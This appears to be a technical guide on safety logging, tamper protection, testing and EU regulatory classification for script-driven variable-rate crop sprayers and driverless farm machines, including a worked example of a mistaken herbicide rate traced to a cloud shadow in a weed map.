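The European Union's Machinery Regulation deals with tampering in Section 1.1.9 of Annex III. "Corruption" here includes accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. The main requirements are:

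- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the regulation's safety requirements, and protect them adequately.
- Hardware that gives access to critical software needs similar protection.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
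- It must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

Section 1.2.1 adds that control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where these could create a hazard.

Neither section mentions scripts. Whether a script counts as critical data probably depends on whether the worst script the machine would accept could injure someone, which is the same test as in the hazard analysis. Independent limits therefore also reduce the amount of data that needs this protection.

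#### The draft standard prEN 50742

The European draft standard prEN 50742 gives manufacturers two ways to meet these requirements (CENELEC, *Safety of machinery*, 2026). A manufacturer that already follows IEC 62443, a series of industrial cybersecurity standards, can build on that work. Others assign each safety function a security level from 0 to 3. Level 0 is for completely isolated systems and adds no requirements.

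| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, programs and devices | Authenticate them | Authenticate them | Authenticate each one uniquely |
| Messages | Check for changes | Check for changes | Use cryptography to reject altered or repeated messages |
| Incoming data | Check against set limits | Also check format and meaning | Also check that values make sense in context |
| Safety software | Check for changes at start-up | Also check periodically, and verify its origin at installation | Make the checks cryptographic |

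The level depends on how badly someone could get hurt and how easily an attack could succeed. CENELEC rules out considering how likely anyone is to target the machine, so a manufacturer can't argue that nobody would attack a sprayer. A safety function reachable over the internet would usually need level 3.

Security measures must not make the machine less safe. If a cryptographic check delayed a stop command by 0.2 seconds, our sprayer would travel another 0.7 m. A wired stop switch on the machine should work without any such check, because a missed stop could kill someone, which is worse than the delay a false stop usually causes.

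The draft has two important gaps for script-driven machines. It covers the machine's connection to outside services but not the services themselves, so it sets no requirements for the recommendation server. Its security levels also apply only to safety functions, so it may not require any protection against a wrong spray rate that injures nobody, even if it pollutes a stream.

The final version of the standard was out for its last vote by early October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. A manufacturer that follows it will gain a presumption of conformity only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

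Farm machinery will also get its own cybersecurity standard, ISO 24882. The draft is CEN's *Agricultural machinery, tractors, and earth-moving machinery* (2025), and publication is planned for July 2027, almost six months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. The draft includes requirements for logging both authorised and unauthorised access, whereas prEN 50742 doesn't require a log entry for access that changes nothing. Designers would do well to log failed attempts now, since these may be the only warning before a successful one.

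### Two records with different purposes

The as-applied record shows only what the machine did. Farmers and agronomists use it to compare treatments, and it can supply data for pesticide records. EU law requires professional pesticide users to record the product, dose, time, area and crop, and to keep those records for at least three years. Since the sprayer measures only the volume of spray, someone has to enter the product and its concentration.

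The safety log has to show why the machine acted as it did. *Farming data collection and exchange system*, a patent application from AGI SureTrack, describes a small device that reads the messages between tractor and implement and adds time and position from its own satellite receiver. The device can record a "deactivation" when a nozzle's flow drops to zero. But zero flow alone doesn't show whether an interlock closed the nozzle, the driver switched it off or dirt blocked it, so a safety log would also need to record the cause.

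The two records also need different editing rules. A farmer may have a good reason to correct the product name in an as-applied record, but nobody should be able to change an entry in the safety log. Any correction to the log should be a new entry that refers to the old one.

### A log entry for one rate change

Suppose this time that the faulty weed map affects only the northern 8 ha of a 20 ha field. The script sets 180 L/ha there and the correct 150 L/ha elsewhere. When the sprayer crosses into the northern part, a good log would record something like this:

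| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,182, with the hash of entry 4,181 |
| Time | 11 May, 10:14:07.3 UTC, from satellite; 8,231.6 s since start-up |
| Position | Coordinates of the boom's centre, accurate to 3 cm; zone 7 |
| Machine software | Sprayer controller 4.2, limits file 11 |
| Script | North field, version 2, with its hash; signature valid |
| Model | Weed-rate model 5.3 |
| Inputs | Weed map of 2 May, field boundary and product label data, each with its hash |
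| Approver | Farm manager, 07:52; reason given: "heavy weeds in north" |
| Previous value | 150 L/ha |
| Requested value | 180 L/ha |
| Value after limits | 180 L/ha (allowed: zero, or 100 to 250) |
| Measured value, 2 s later | 86 L/min, or 179 L/ha; nozzle pressure 2.9 bar |
| Interlocks | Boom unfolded, speed above 2 km/h, position valid and inside the field, driver in seat |
| Override | None |

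The log needs separate lines for the requested value and the value after limits. If a limit had cut the rate to 165 L/ha, a log with only the final value would not show that the model's requested rate was higher.

The measured value comes two seconds later to allow for the pump's delay. The pressure reading is a check on the flow meter. If these nozzles need 2.0 bar at 150 L/ha, they need 2.9 bar at 180 L/ha.

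Items such as the model version and the approver stay the same throughout the job, so the machine can record them once at the start and refer to them in later entries.

A hash can show that a copy of the weed map is genuine, but nobody can recreate the map from it, so the company has to keep the map for as long as the log. It should also keep the version of the model it used so that an investigator can run it again. If a language model wrote the script, the log should include the full request and answer, because the provider may retire the model and the same request can produce different answers.

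### Keeping the log accurate and complete

**Clock errors put logged events in the wrong place.** If the valve controller's clock is three seconds off at 12 km/h, the log could show the nozzles open across a 10 m buffer strip even though they closed at its edge.

An ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day. After a week without correction, the error would be 12 seconds, or 40 m of travel at 12 km/h. Mixing time standards can cause a larger error, because GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of UTC, which corresponds to 60 m at the same speed.

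All the controllers should take their time from one source and record it in UTC. Each log entry should also include the time since start-up, which keeps events in order if the clock jumps. When the machine corrects its clock, it should log the size of the correction and leave earlier entries unchanged. CENELEC's draft allows a simple running counter instead of a clock. A counter can put one device's entries in order but can't match them with another device's.

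**Tampering** is easier to detect if each entry includes a hash of the one before:

hash(n) = H(entry(n), hash(n − 1))

where H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Someone with full control of the device could recalculate every later hash, or delete the last hour of entries. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the machine should regularly send its latest hash and entry number to both the manufacturer and the farmer. Either could then show that the other's copy had changed.

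**Storage** needs are small for measurements and large for video. If the sprayer saves 100 bytes of measurements ten times a second and works 500 hours a year, it produces 1.8 GB a year, or 9 GB in five years. A single camera recording at 5 megabits per second would produce 9 GB in four hours. To save space, the machine can keep a short loop of video and save only the minute around each stop, alarm or override.

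The machine should write each log entry to its own memory first and upload it when it can, so that a lost connection doesn't leave a gap in the log. Numbering the entries lets the server distinguish a late upload from a missing entry. A brief "still running" entry every minute also shows whether the machine was off or the logging had failed during a silent period.

A poor connection also delays security updates. Mohamad and colleagues list limited connectivity among the things that complicate cybersecurity at forestry sites, and remote fields have the same problem. If someone steals a signing key, a machine that is offline won't receive the warning. Making scripts expire after a few days limits how long a thief could use the key.

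### How long the law requires the data

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets two retention periods. The machine's log of interventions, and of safety-software versions uploaded after the sale, must cover the five years after each upload. For systems with self-evolving behaviour, which roughly means behaviour that comes from machine learning, the machine must record data on the safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems and keep that data for one year.

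The following table applies the two periods to a self-propelled, driverless version of the sprayer, assuming that its obstacle detector counts as self-evolving.

| Event | Required retention |
|---|---|
| A dealer installs new obstacle-detection software | Five years |
| Someone raises the stored speed cap from 15 to 20 km/h | Five years |
| The detector decides that a shape ahead is not a person | One year |
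| A script changes the rate from 150 to 180 L/ha | None, if the rate affects no safety function |
| The software company updates the model on its server | None |

The 180 L/ha error would therefore probably not appear in either of the required logs. CENELEC's draft supports this reading, since it doesn't count normal operational changes as interventions. It also sets a low minimum for log entries, which must give the type of intervention and a way to match it with other events, but need not give the old value, the new value or the person responsible. A log could meet that minimum by showing that someone had changed the safety settings, without showing that the speed cap had gone from 15 to 20 km/h.

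### Who can see the data

The records are kept for both periods "exclusively" to show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine meets Annex III. A farmer whose crop has died, a walker hit by spray or an insurer investigating the accident would have to rely on other laws, a contract or a court order to see the records, because the section gives them no access.

One year can also be too short, because some herbicides stay in the soil and damage the next crop. If the sprayer treated a field in May 2027, the damage might not appear until June 2028, and by then the manufacturer could have deleted the decision data.

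There are reasons to restrict access. A full log could reveal how a company's model works, expose security details or include data from other growers. It also shows where employees were and what they did. A rule that let anyone demand the data might discourage manufacturers from recording more than the minimum.

These reasons justify withholding some of the data, but not leaving the only copy with the manufacturer, which may be partly to blame for the accident. The farmer should automatically receive the log entries for each job, including requested and measured rates, limits, interlocks and overrides. An independent investigator could see the model and its inputs under a confidentiality agreement. After an accident, the machine should lock the relevant entries so that routine deletion can't remove them.

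It is unclear whether "exclusively" also prevents a manufacturer from using the required logs for other purposes. The safest course is to keep a separate operational log and agree with the farmer on who may read it and for how long. The EU's Data Act can help farmers by giving users of connected products access to the data those products generate. It is less useful for data that a company's model has derived, and it doesn't give this access to an injured bystander, who isn't a user.

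Sharing records more widely creates further risks. AGI SureTrack's patent application describes an online exchange for farm records and lists insurers, seed companies and government bodies among those interested in which parts of a field a farmer treated. A farmer who agrees to share yields with a seed company may not expect an insurer to see every override.

### One mistaken application, reconstructed twice

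Three weeks after the sprayer treated the 20 ha field, the crop in the northern 8 ha turns yellow. The farmer asks an agronomist to find out why.

**With the as-applied record alone,** the agronomist can see that the north received about 180 L/ha and the rest about 150. The script contains the same rates, so the sprayer appears to have worked correctly. But several explanations fit:

- The north really had more weeds, and the higher rate was intentional.
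- The weed map was wrong.
- Someone typed the wrong rate into the script.
- Someone altered the file after the manager approved it.
- The flow meter was faulty, and the true rate was different.

The agronomist can no longer count the weeds because the herbicide has killed them. The manager remembers approving the script but not what the screen showed. Investigators could easily conclude that the machine did as instructed.

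With the full log, the agronomist can check these explanations one at a time. The script's hash matches the file that the manager signed, so nobody altered it afterwards. The model's stored output also contains the 180 L/ha figure, which rules out a typing error. The recorded pressure is consistent with the flow meter reading, so the sprayer did apply about 179 L/ha.

The weeds and the map remain to be checked. The agronomist compares the weed map of 2 May with the satellite image it was made from and finds that the software has classified a cloud shadow over the north of the field as dense weeds.

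The log also helps prevent further mistakes. A search for the same satellite image finds four other fields, two of them not yet sprayed, and the software company withdraws their scripts. The manager's reason for approval, "heavy weeds in north", came from the map, so the farm now requires someone to walk the field before approving an increase of that size.

Neither record proves that the extra herbicide turned the crop yellow, since frost or waterlogged soil could have done the same. Both records show where the rate changed, so the agronomist compares plants on either side of that line to test whether the herbicide was the cause.

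## Testing before release and after each change

A test on the stored satellite image behind the weed map could have caught the cloud shadow before any sprayer left the yard. Tests on stored data take little time or money, while others need real electronics, a field or a whole season. Running the stored-data tests first leaves fewer faults to find in the slower, more expensive ones.

### Six stages and what each can show

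| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past fields | Whether new scripts pass the checks and avoid known mistakes | What a rate that nobody applied would have done to the crop |
| 2. Simulation | How the control logic handles thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | Anything missing from the simulator, such as a sticking valve |
| 3. Control units on a bench, with injected faults | How the real electronics respond, and how fast | What the boom, the liquid and the ground do |
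| 4. Closed field, with water in the tank | Where the liquid lands and where the machine stops | Effects of the product, and of weather that didn't occur that week |
| 5. Supervised work on a crop | Behaviour on ordinary jobs, with someone ready to step in | Faults too rare to appear in one season |
| 6. Wider release, a few farms at a time | Rare faults and unfamiliar conditions | Faults that leave no trace in the log |

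Replay overstates the model's performance if the model was trained on the same fields. Two zones in one field share soil and weather, so the team should hold back whole farms and whole years from training. The replay set should also contain every past mistake, including the cloud shadow error.

In bench tests, a computer simulates the tractor while engineers cut cables, lower the supply voltage, freeze a message counter or resend an old message. They also check ordinary ISOBUS behaviour on the bench. *Accelerating multi-sensor application development for Isobus-based agriculture machinery*, an article by Ngure and Dobariya about one vendor's development tools, lists prescription-map handling and implement reporting among the challenges for engineers.

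Field trials reveal hazards that are easy to miss during planning. Konya and Kikuchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis, Safety Assurance Requirements, and Safety Evaluation Test*, describe trials of driverless tractors, rice transplanters and combine harvesters in Japan. In one trial, the second of two combines set off too soon after the first. A status light on a combine's right side couldn't be seen from the left, and a satellite base station's battery ran low, which stopped the machine.

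During supervised work, the team should log every intervention and work out what would have happened without it, because an attentive driver can make an unsafe machine look safe.

### Pass criteria for the example sprayer

A team should write its pass criteria before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The criteria below would suit our sprayer. They use limits from the earlier examples and some assumed times.

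| Test | Pass if |
|---|---|
| Stop the controller's messages while spraying | All nozzles close within 3 m of the last good message |
| Load the 1,403 L/ha script | The controller rejects the file and nothing flows |
| Drive across a 10 m buffer strip | No water lands on the strip |
| Change the target from 150 to 180 L/ha | The rate is within 5% of the new target after 2 s and stays there |
| Make the flow meter read 10% low | An alarm sounds within 5 s |
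| Unplug the implement bus and press the wired stop switch | Flow stops within 0.5 s |
| Cut the power and restore it | The nozzles stay closed until the operator restarts the spraying |
| Have the sprayer request 20 km/h | The tractor never exceeds 15 km/h |
| Driverless version: put a dummy ahead of the tractor, then ahead of the boom tip | The machine stops without contact and the nozzles close |

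Testers should measure the results with instruments separate from the sprayer's logging system. Trays on the buffer strip and a flow sensor at the outermost nozzle will detect water that the log does not record.

The design described earlier closes the nozzles in 0.9 seconds, which just meets the first test's 3 m limit at 12 km/h. At 15 km/h, which the tractor also allows, the sprayer travels 3.75 m in that time and fails. The designer would have to shorten the detection time or lower the speed limit beside streams.

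Sprayer makers already have a standard method for testing the rate change. It records how long the spray volume stays more than 10% away from a stable reference value (iTeh Standards, *ISO 5682-3:2017*).

### A published test of how fast sprayers change rate

Meena (2023), in *Evaluating Performance of Current Spray Technologies for Site-Specific Pesticide Applications*, timed two control systems on a sprayer with 13 nozzles and a 5.9 m boom. One was a conventional rate controller, which changes flow by changing pressure. The other used pulse width modulation (PWM), in which a valve at each nozzle opens and closes rapidly and the controller varies the share of time it stays open.

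Meena simulated three ground speeds and set three target rates. When spraying started at a single target rate, the conventional controller needed 1.1 to 4.0 seconds to settle and PWM needed 0.1 to 1.35 seconds. In the slowest case, a sprayer at 12.9 km/h would travel 14.4 m before the conventional controller settled, compared with 4.8 m for PWM. A separate test measured changes from one rate to another. These are two of the six changes:

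| Change in target | System | 12.9 km/h | 16.1 km/h | 19.3 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140.3 to 93.5 L/ha | Conventional | 3.21 s | 1.68 s | 1.50 s |
| 140.3 to 93.5 L/ha | PWM | 0.83 s | 0.24 s | 0.15 s |
| 93.5 to 116.1 L/ha | Conventional | 0.51 s | 0.63 s | 0.49 s |
| 93.5 to 116.1 L/ha | PWM | 0.46 s | 1.18 s | 0.16 s |

Meena concludes that PWM is faster, and most of the results support this. But at 16.1 km/h, PWM took nearly twice as long as the conventional controller for both of the smaller rate increases, a statistically significant difference. Tests at only the lowest and highest speeds would have missed this.

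With a two-second limit, PWM would pass all the rate-change tests, while the conventional controller would fail two, both large changes at the lowest speed. Meena simulated the ground speed, so the results don't account for wheel slip or a bouncing boom, and the closed-field stage has to cover both. Meena also left the controller's look-ahead and delay settings for later work.

### What ISO 18497-4 asks for

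The fourth part of the standard on automated farm machinery covers verification and validation. Verification means checking that a safeguard meets its specification. Validation means judging whether the safeguards, and the tests behind them, reduce the risk as intended. ISO lists five verification methods:

- inspection or observation, without special equipment
- measurement against a specified value or limit
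- tests under normal and abnormal conditions, including fault injection, endurance and obstacle detection
- simulation
- analysis, such as working through the effects of each possible component failure

A table in the standard lists the minimum methods for each requirement in the first three parts, and many requirements need at least two. For validation, the manufacturer checks whether the methods and test conditions were appropriate, the risk has fallen as planned, each control reaches its required performance level, and the instructions for users are adequate.

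The standard's main clauses set no stopping distance or number of repeats. An annex gives about 25 pages of example test procedures, but only as guidance. The standard excludes public roads and applies only to significant hazards, so a manufacturer could follow it completely without testing whether the sprayer rejects a wrong but harmless rate.

In early 2024, before ISO published the current edition of ISO 18497, industry experts at a workshop held by VDMA and AEF also judged the standard's test specifications insufficient for bringing autonomous machines safely to market. According to *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy*, a new working group is therefore developing tests of human detection that cover the whole system, including sensors, software and safety functions.

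### Japan's NARO tests

Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO) has inspected driverless farm machines since 2018. NARO's *Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (tractors)* (2021) applies to tractors that work without a driver while an operator supervises from in or near the field. It has six parts:

1. an inspection of the equipment
2. a check that autonomous work can't start in manual mode
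3. a check of the status indicators
4. obstacle detection
5. other safety functions, including a stop when the remote control loses its connection
6. a complete job in a field

In the obstacle-detection test, the tractor drives at its highest permitted speed on flat pavement towards an object 80 cm high. The tractor must warn when the object enters the warning zone and stop without contact when the object enters the hazard zone. NARO places the object on the tractor's centre line and in line with the outermost edges of the machine, including the implement. On our sprayer, those edges would be the boom tips.

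The field test takes place in a rectangle of at least 50 by 20 m, and the machine must stay inside it. A machine with a 24 m boom would need a larger rectangle. Konya and Kikuchi describe the criteria as minimum requirements and note that current technology does not deal effectively with falls and overturns, which are often fatal.

NARO has since added combine harvesters to its inspections. The combine test uses a human-shaped target from car-brake testing so that it also works for AI cameras that distinguish people from other objects, according to Japan Finance Corporation's *ロボットコンバインの安全性に関する検査の主要な実施方法と基準* (2025). A camera trained to recognise people might ignore the older target, which is little more than two stacked cylinders.

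### AgrifoodTEF test sites in Europe

AgrifoodTEF is a European network of physical and digital test facilities for farm AI and robots. According to Fondazione Edmund Mach's *AgriFoodTEF*, it has national nodes in Italy, Germany and France, and smaller partners elsewhere. In Sweden, the research institute RISE offers companies free tests through the network.

The French site at Montoldre runs the ARPA (Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment) tests. AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 1* test takes about three days and uses a laser tracker to measure how a robot stops for the standard obstacle. Its *ARPA 4* test takes about five days and uses mannequins among artificial crop rows. One mannequin is a heated child dummy that stands or lies in the robot's path, according to *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025). Other ARPA tests put the robot's sensors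 in a chamber with artificial fog and rain, or send the robot round a field with awkward corners.

Other members of the network offer tests for earlier stages or other functions. AgrifoodTEF's *Simulation-based Testing for Automated Agricultural Machines* offers virtual tests of obstacle detection, emergency stops and virtual boundaries. Its *Testing and validation of autonomous agricultural vehicle trajectory control systems* describes a Polish service that measures how well a machine keeps to its path and whether it stops before the edge of its work area.

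The ARPA report belongs only to the manufacturer that ordered it, so a farmer who wants to see it has to ask the manufacturer. Piovaccari and colleagues point out that no internationally recognised certification exists yet, and a test report doesn't replace the third-party conformity assessment that some machines need.

Neither the NARO tests nor the ARPA tests check whether a script's rate suits the field.

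### How much a run of clean tests proves

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Clean trials, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
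|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If our sprayer closes its nozzles correctly in all 300 lost-message tests, the team can claim only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. In a fleet of 1,000 sprayers that each lose messages beside a stream 20 times a season, a 1% failure rate would still mean 200 failures.

Some test schemes use far fewer trials. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a British procedure for small farm robots, requires a detection rate of at least 95%, a reaction within 0.5 seconds and no collisions, with each trial repeated at least five times. A robot that misses one obstacle in ten would still detect the obstacle in all five trials 59% of the time. Testers would need 59 detections in a row to support the 95% figure.

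A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. If the team then fixes the fault, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different design. Dropping the failed trial as a bad run would invalidate the calculation.

An automated bench can run one lost-message test a minute, so 3,000 tests take 50 hours. Field testing is slower. If one sprayer works 500 hours without a dangerous failure, the result shows only that such failures probably occur less than once in 167 hours. Twenty sprayers with the same record would raise that figure to about 3,300 hours, still far short of the decades expected of a safety-related control. The case for a safety function therefore also has to rest on its design and on an analysis of how its parts fail.

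### Why 300 runs may count as far fewer

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the machine will meet. Fifty passes through one field share the same soil, crop height and light. If the obstacle detector works in short wheat in May, all fifty will probably succeed, but none will show how well it works in tall maize in September. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* gives similar contrasts for sensors, which face dust in dry straw but mud, droplets or fog in wet conditions.

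A rough correction from survey statistics is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs in each field and r is the correlation between runs in the same field. With r at 0.1 (an assumed value), 300 runs in six fields count as about 51, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 6%. The same 300 runs spread over 30 fields count as 158, with a bound of about 2%. A team with no failures can't estimate r from its own results, so it should visit many fields instead of repeating runs in a few.

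Testing a recommendation model on more fields doesn't make up for testing it in too few seasons. A model tested on 300 farms in one dry spring is still untested in a wet year, when its errors could affect every farm at once. Running the model on data from past years helps, provided that it wasn't trained on that data.

### Faults invented by language models

Real faults are rare in recorded data, which makes fault detectors hard to test. In *Enhancing the Evaluation of Fault Detection Models in Smart Agriculture*, Lindia, Cantini and colleagues used a language model to create artificial faults. They first tested how well four models could estimate the normal ranges of 26 signals from a New Holland tractor. GPT-4o did best, with an average overlap of 0.68 with the real ranges, where 1 is a perfect match.

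GPT-4o then described four faults: a jump in fuel use, an overheating engine, unstable torque and a falling battery voltage. A second agent wrote code that added these faults to clean recordings. The detector was a neural network trained to reproduce normal data, and it flagged whatever it reproduced badly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90, 1.00, 0.76 and 1.00 on the four faults, respectively.

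The high scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The battery fault pushed the voltage below 11.37 V, the lowest value in the real recordings, so a simple threshold would also have caught it. The fuel fault is physically impossible. GPT-4o gave the normal range as 50–70 km per litre at 5–10 litres per hour, which implies a speed of at least 250 km/h, but the tractor's highest recorded speed was 18.5 km/h. The study also included no real faults for comparison.

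Newer models would probably avoid that mistake, but an edited recording can still miss how one fault changes other signals on a working machine. When our flow meter reads low, the controller compensates and the pressure rises. A log edited to lower only the flow reading shows a fault that can't occur while the controller is working, and a detector could learn to find that inconsistency instead of the fault.

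Language models can still help by suggesting faults that a team hasn't thought of and writing the code to inject them. Engineers should check each fault against the physics, then inject it on the bench, where the real controller can react. They should also keep some real faults from repair records for a final test. They should never count invented faults in the 3/n calculation, because nobody knows how closely these resemble the faults that will occur.

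### Which tests to repeat after a change

| Change | Repeat | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
| New model version with the same outputs and machine limits | Replay, script checks, first jobs under supervision | Bench and stopping tests |
| Model may now set something new, such as working depth | Hazard analysis, then all six stages | Tests of unrelated functions |
| New implement or wider boom | Bench faults, rate changes, boundary and obstacle tests | Replay, if the recommendation doesn't depend on the implement |
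| New nozzles or flow meter | Rate limits, flow and pressure checks with water | Obstacle tests |
| Software update in the cab or a control unit | Script loading, all bench faults, a short test with water | Replay, if the update doesn't affect how the machine reads scripts |
| New crop or region | ODD review, replay, supervised work, and obstacle tests if the crop hides people | Bench tests |

A new display needs a loading test even if it supports the same file formats. When the magazine profi tried variable-rate sowing with seven tractors, it found that loading a map could be complicated, starting with having to put the files in the correct folder (*Seven ISObus systems compared*). The test should therefore use the farm's own software, display and implement together.

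Changes to a remote model are easier to overlook. The software company can retrain it or switch to another language model overnight, while the sprayer keeps the same parts, software version and test certificate. The farmer may not notice until the application rates look different. If the company buys its language model from a supplier, even its own engineers may not know it has changed.

Each script should include the model's version number in its signed contents, and the farm's software should reject versions that nobody has approved. To catch unannounced changes, the company can send the live service data from the same 200 past fields every night and compare the answers with stored ones. If the answer for any zone differs by more than 5%, the service stops releasing scripts until someone has found out why. A new version can run alongside the old one for a few weeks without controlling anything,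 and the company should keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

Frequent updates also limit what field experience can prove. If a company replaces its model after every 40 fields, a version that made no errors in those fields could still have an error rate of about 7%. The nozzle shut-off's test results remain valid after each update, as long as its own hardware, software and limits stay the same.

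## Which laws and standards apply to which part

The law determines who must check a machine's test results and who is responsible for a failure. Passing the tests doesn't by itself entitle anyone to sell or use the machine. Different laws apply to the tractor, the sprayer behind it and the server that generated the script.

### Splitting the system into parts

A builder can classify a system for the European market in six steps:

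1. List the tractor, the implement, the on-board software and the remote recommender, and note who sells each one.
2. Check whether the vehicle falls under Regulation 167/2013, the EU's type-approval law for farm and forestry tractors.
3. Put implements and other powered machines under the Machinery Regulation.
4. For each piece of software, ask whether it performs a safety function.
5. If it does, ask whether its behaviour comes from machine learning, because this can make an outside assessment compulsory.
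6. Add the laws on cybersecurity, pesticides and workplaces, which apply alongside the others.

Under type approval, a national authority approves a vehicle model before the maker may sell it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes tractors covered by the type-approval rules in Regulation 167/2013, and parts and equipment designed for those tractors. It does cover machinery mounted on them, and it covers our trailed sprayer as "interchangeable equipment", which an operator attaches to a tractor to give it a new function.

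Both laws apply in the speed example from the hazard analysis. The sprayer, which is under the Machinery Regulation, requests 20 km/h, and the tractor's 15 km/h cap rejects the request. The sprayer's maker still has to prevent hazardous situations in its own control system, so it can't assume that every tractor has a cap.

A driverless tractor is harder to classify because the detailed type-approval rules are written for tractors with a driver, with requirements for seats, controls and field of view. If a machine without a cab falls outside those rules, the Machinery Regulation applies, since according to its recitals it covers vehicles not subject to tractor type approval. That regulation contains the supervision rules for driverless machines, so a maker should get the approval authority's written answer on which rules apply before designing the remote link.

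Software built into the sprayer counts as part of the sprayer. Software that a company sells separately can be a "safety component", a product in its own right, if it performs a safety function. A company that sells a person-detection program to several sprayer makers may therefore have the same duties as a machinery manufacturer.

A recommendation server has no moving parts and normally performs no safety function, so the Machinery Regulation doesn't apply to it directly. The sprayer's maker must ensure that connecting the sprayer to the server can't create a hazard.

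The regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Which of the two applies depends on when each individual machine first reaches the market. A sprayer that the maker supplies to a dealer on 15 January 2027 can stay on sale under the old rules, but an identical one supplied a week later must meet the new ones.

Someone who changes a machine after it is sold can become its manufacturer under the rules if the change is a "substantial modification". This means a physical or digital change that the original maker didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changes to the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. Loading an ordinary script isn't a substantial modification, because the maker designed the sprayer to accept scripts. Adding software that lets a script set the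 speed of a self-propelled sprayer might be one.

Whoever makes such a change has to assess the modified machine and declare that it conforms. The exemption for people who modify their own machines covers only non-professional users, so it doesn't apply to farmers. Official guidance may take time, since the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" on this subject.

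### Who assesses the machine before sale

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need more than the maker's own assessment. A notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a member state, carries out any outside assessment.

| Category | Farm example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed in Annex I | An ordinary sprayer or planter | The manufacturer |
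| Annex I, Part B | A separately sold person detector with hand-written rules | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Part A | A person detector with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning | A notified body |

For a Part A product, the notified body can examine a sample of the model, the maker's whole quality system, or each unit. A company that builds thousands of identical detectors would probably choose one of the first two, and a workshop that builds a single robot would have that unit examined.

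Part A covers safety components sold separately and safety systems built into a machine. When the system is built in, the notified body assesses only the learned system, so a sprayer with a built-in detector doesn't need outside assessment of its pump or boom. A sprayer maker can also buy a detector that is already certified. According to the recitals, fitting it doesn't by itself oblige the maker to have the sprayer certified again.

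### The dispute over "self-evolving" behaviour

A typical person detector is a neural network that is trained on images before sale and doesn't change afterward. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and experts disagree about whether such a network qualifies. The testing company Intertek (2025) asks whether the law covers only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that adapted their parameters during training.

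Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* supports the broad reading, under which a network with fixed parameters may count as self-evolving if it learned to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells AI services to manufacturers, so it has a commercial interest in this reading, but the recitals give the reading some support. They list dependence on data and opacity among the reasons for outside assessment, and a fixed network has both. Intertek also points out that most deployed systems stop learning before they go into use, so the narrow reading would exclude them.

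The narrow reading fits the wording better. The law refers to both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats these as separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the requirement of self-evolving behaviour would be redundant.

One recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed network fits the first condition because it can no longer learn, but it fits the second poorly because nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. The recital can therefore be used to argue both for and against exempting such a network.

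Stefano Boy, who leads the Editorial Group's work on AI safety functions, has written that the law's approach to new technology leaves room for confusion. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported a "wide variety of positions" on the subject. By November, the group had finished four chapters of its guide but not the one on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The group's guide won't be legally binding.

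Until the question is settled, using a notified body is the safer choice for a detector that keeps a driverless sprayer from hitting people. A maker who wrongly takes the narrow reading will have sold machines without a compulsory assessment and may have to withdraw them, whereas wrongly taking the broad reading only means paying for an assessment that wasn't needed.

Updates need care under both readings. If a company retrains its detector every winter and sends out the new version, the network hasn't evolved by itself, but the notified body has assessed only the old version. Under the recitals, the maker's risk assessment should also cover software updates it already plans.

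### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in the act's Annex I, or is such a product itself, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. For products under Section B laws, the EU writes the requirements into each product law instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Tractor type approval was already in Section B, so the same approach now applies to the tractor and the sprayer.

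The change took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the main law. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either asks for more time. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

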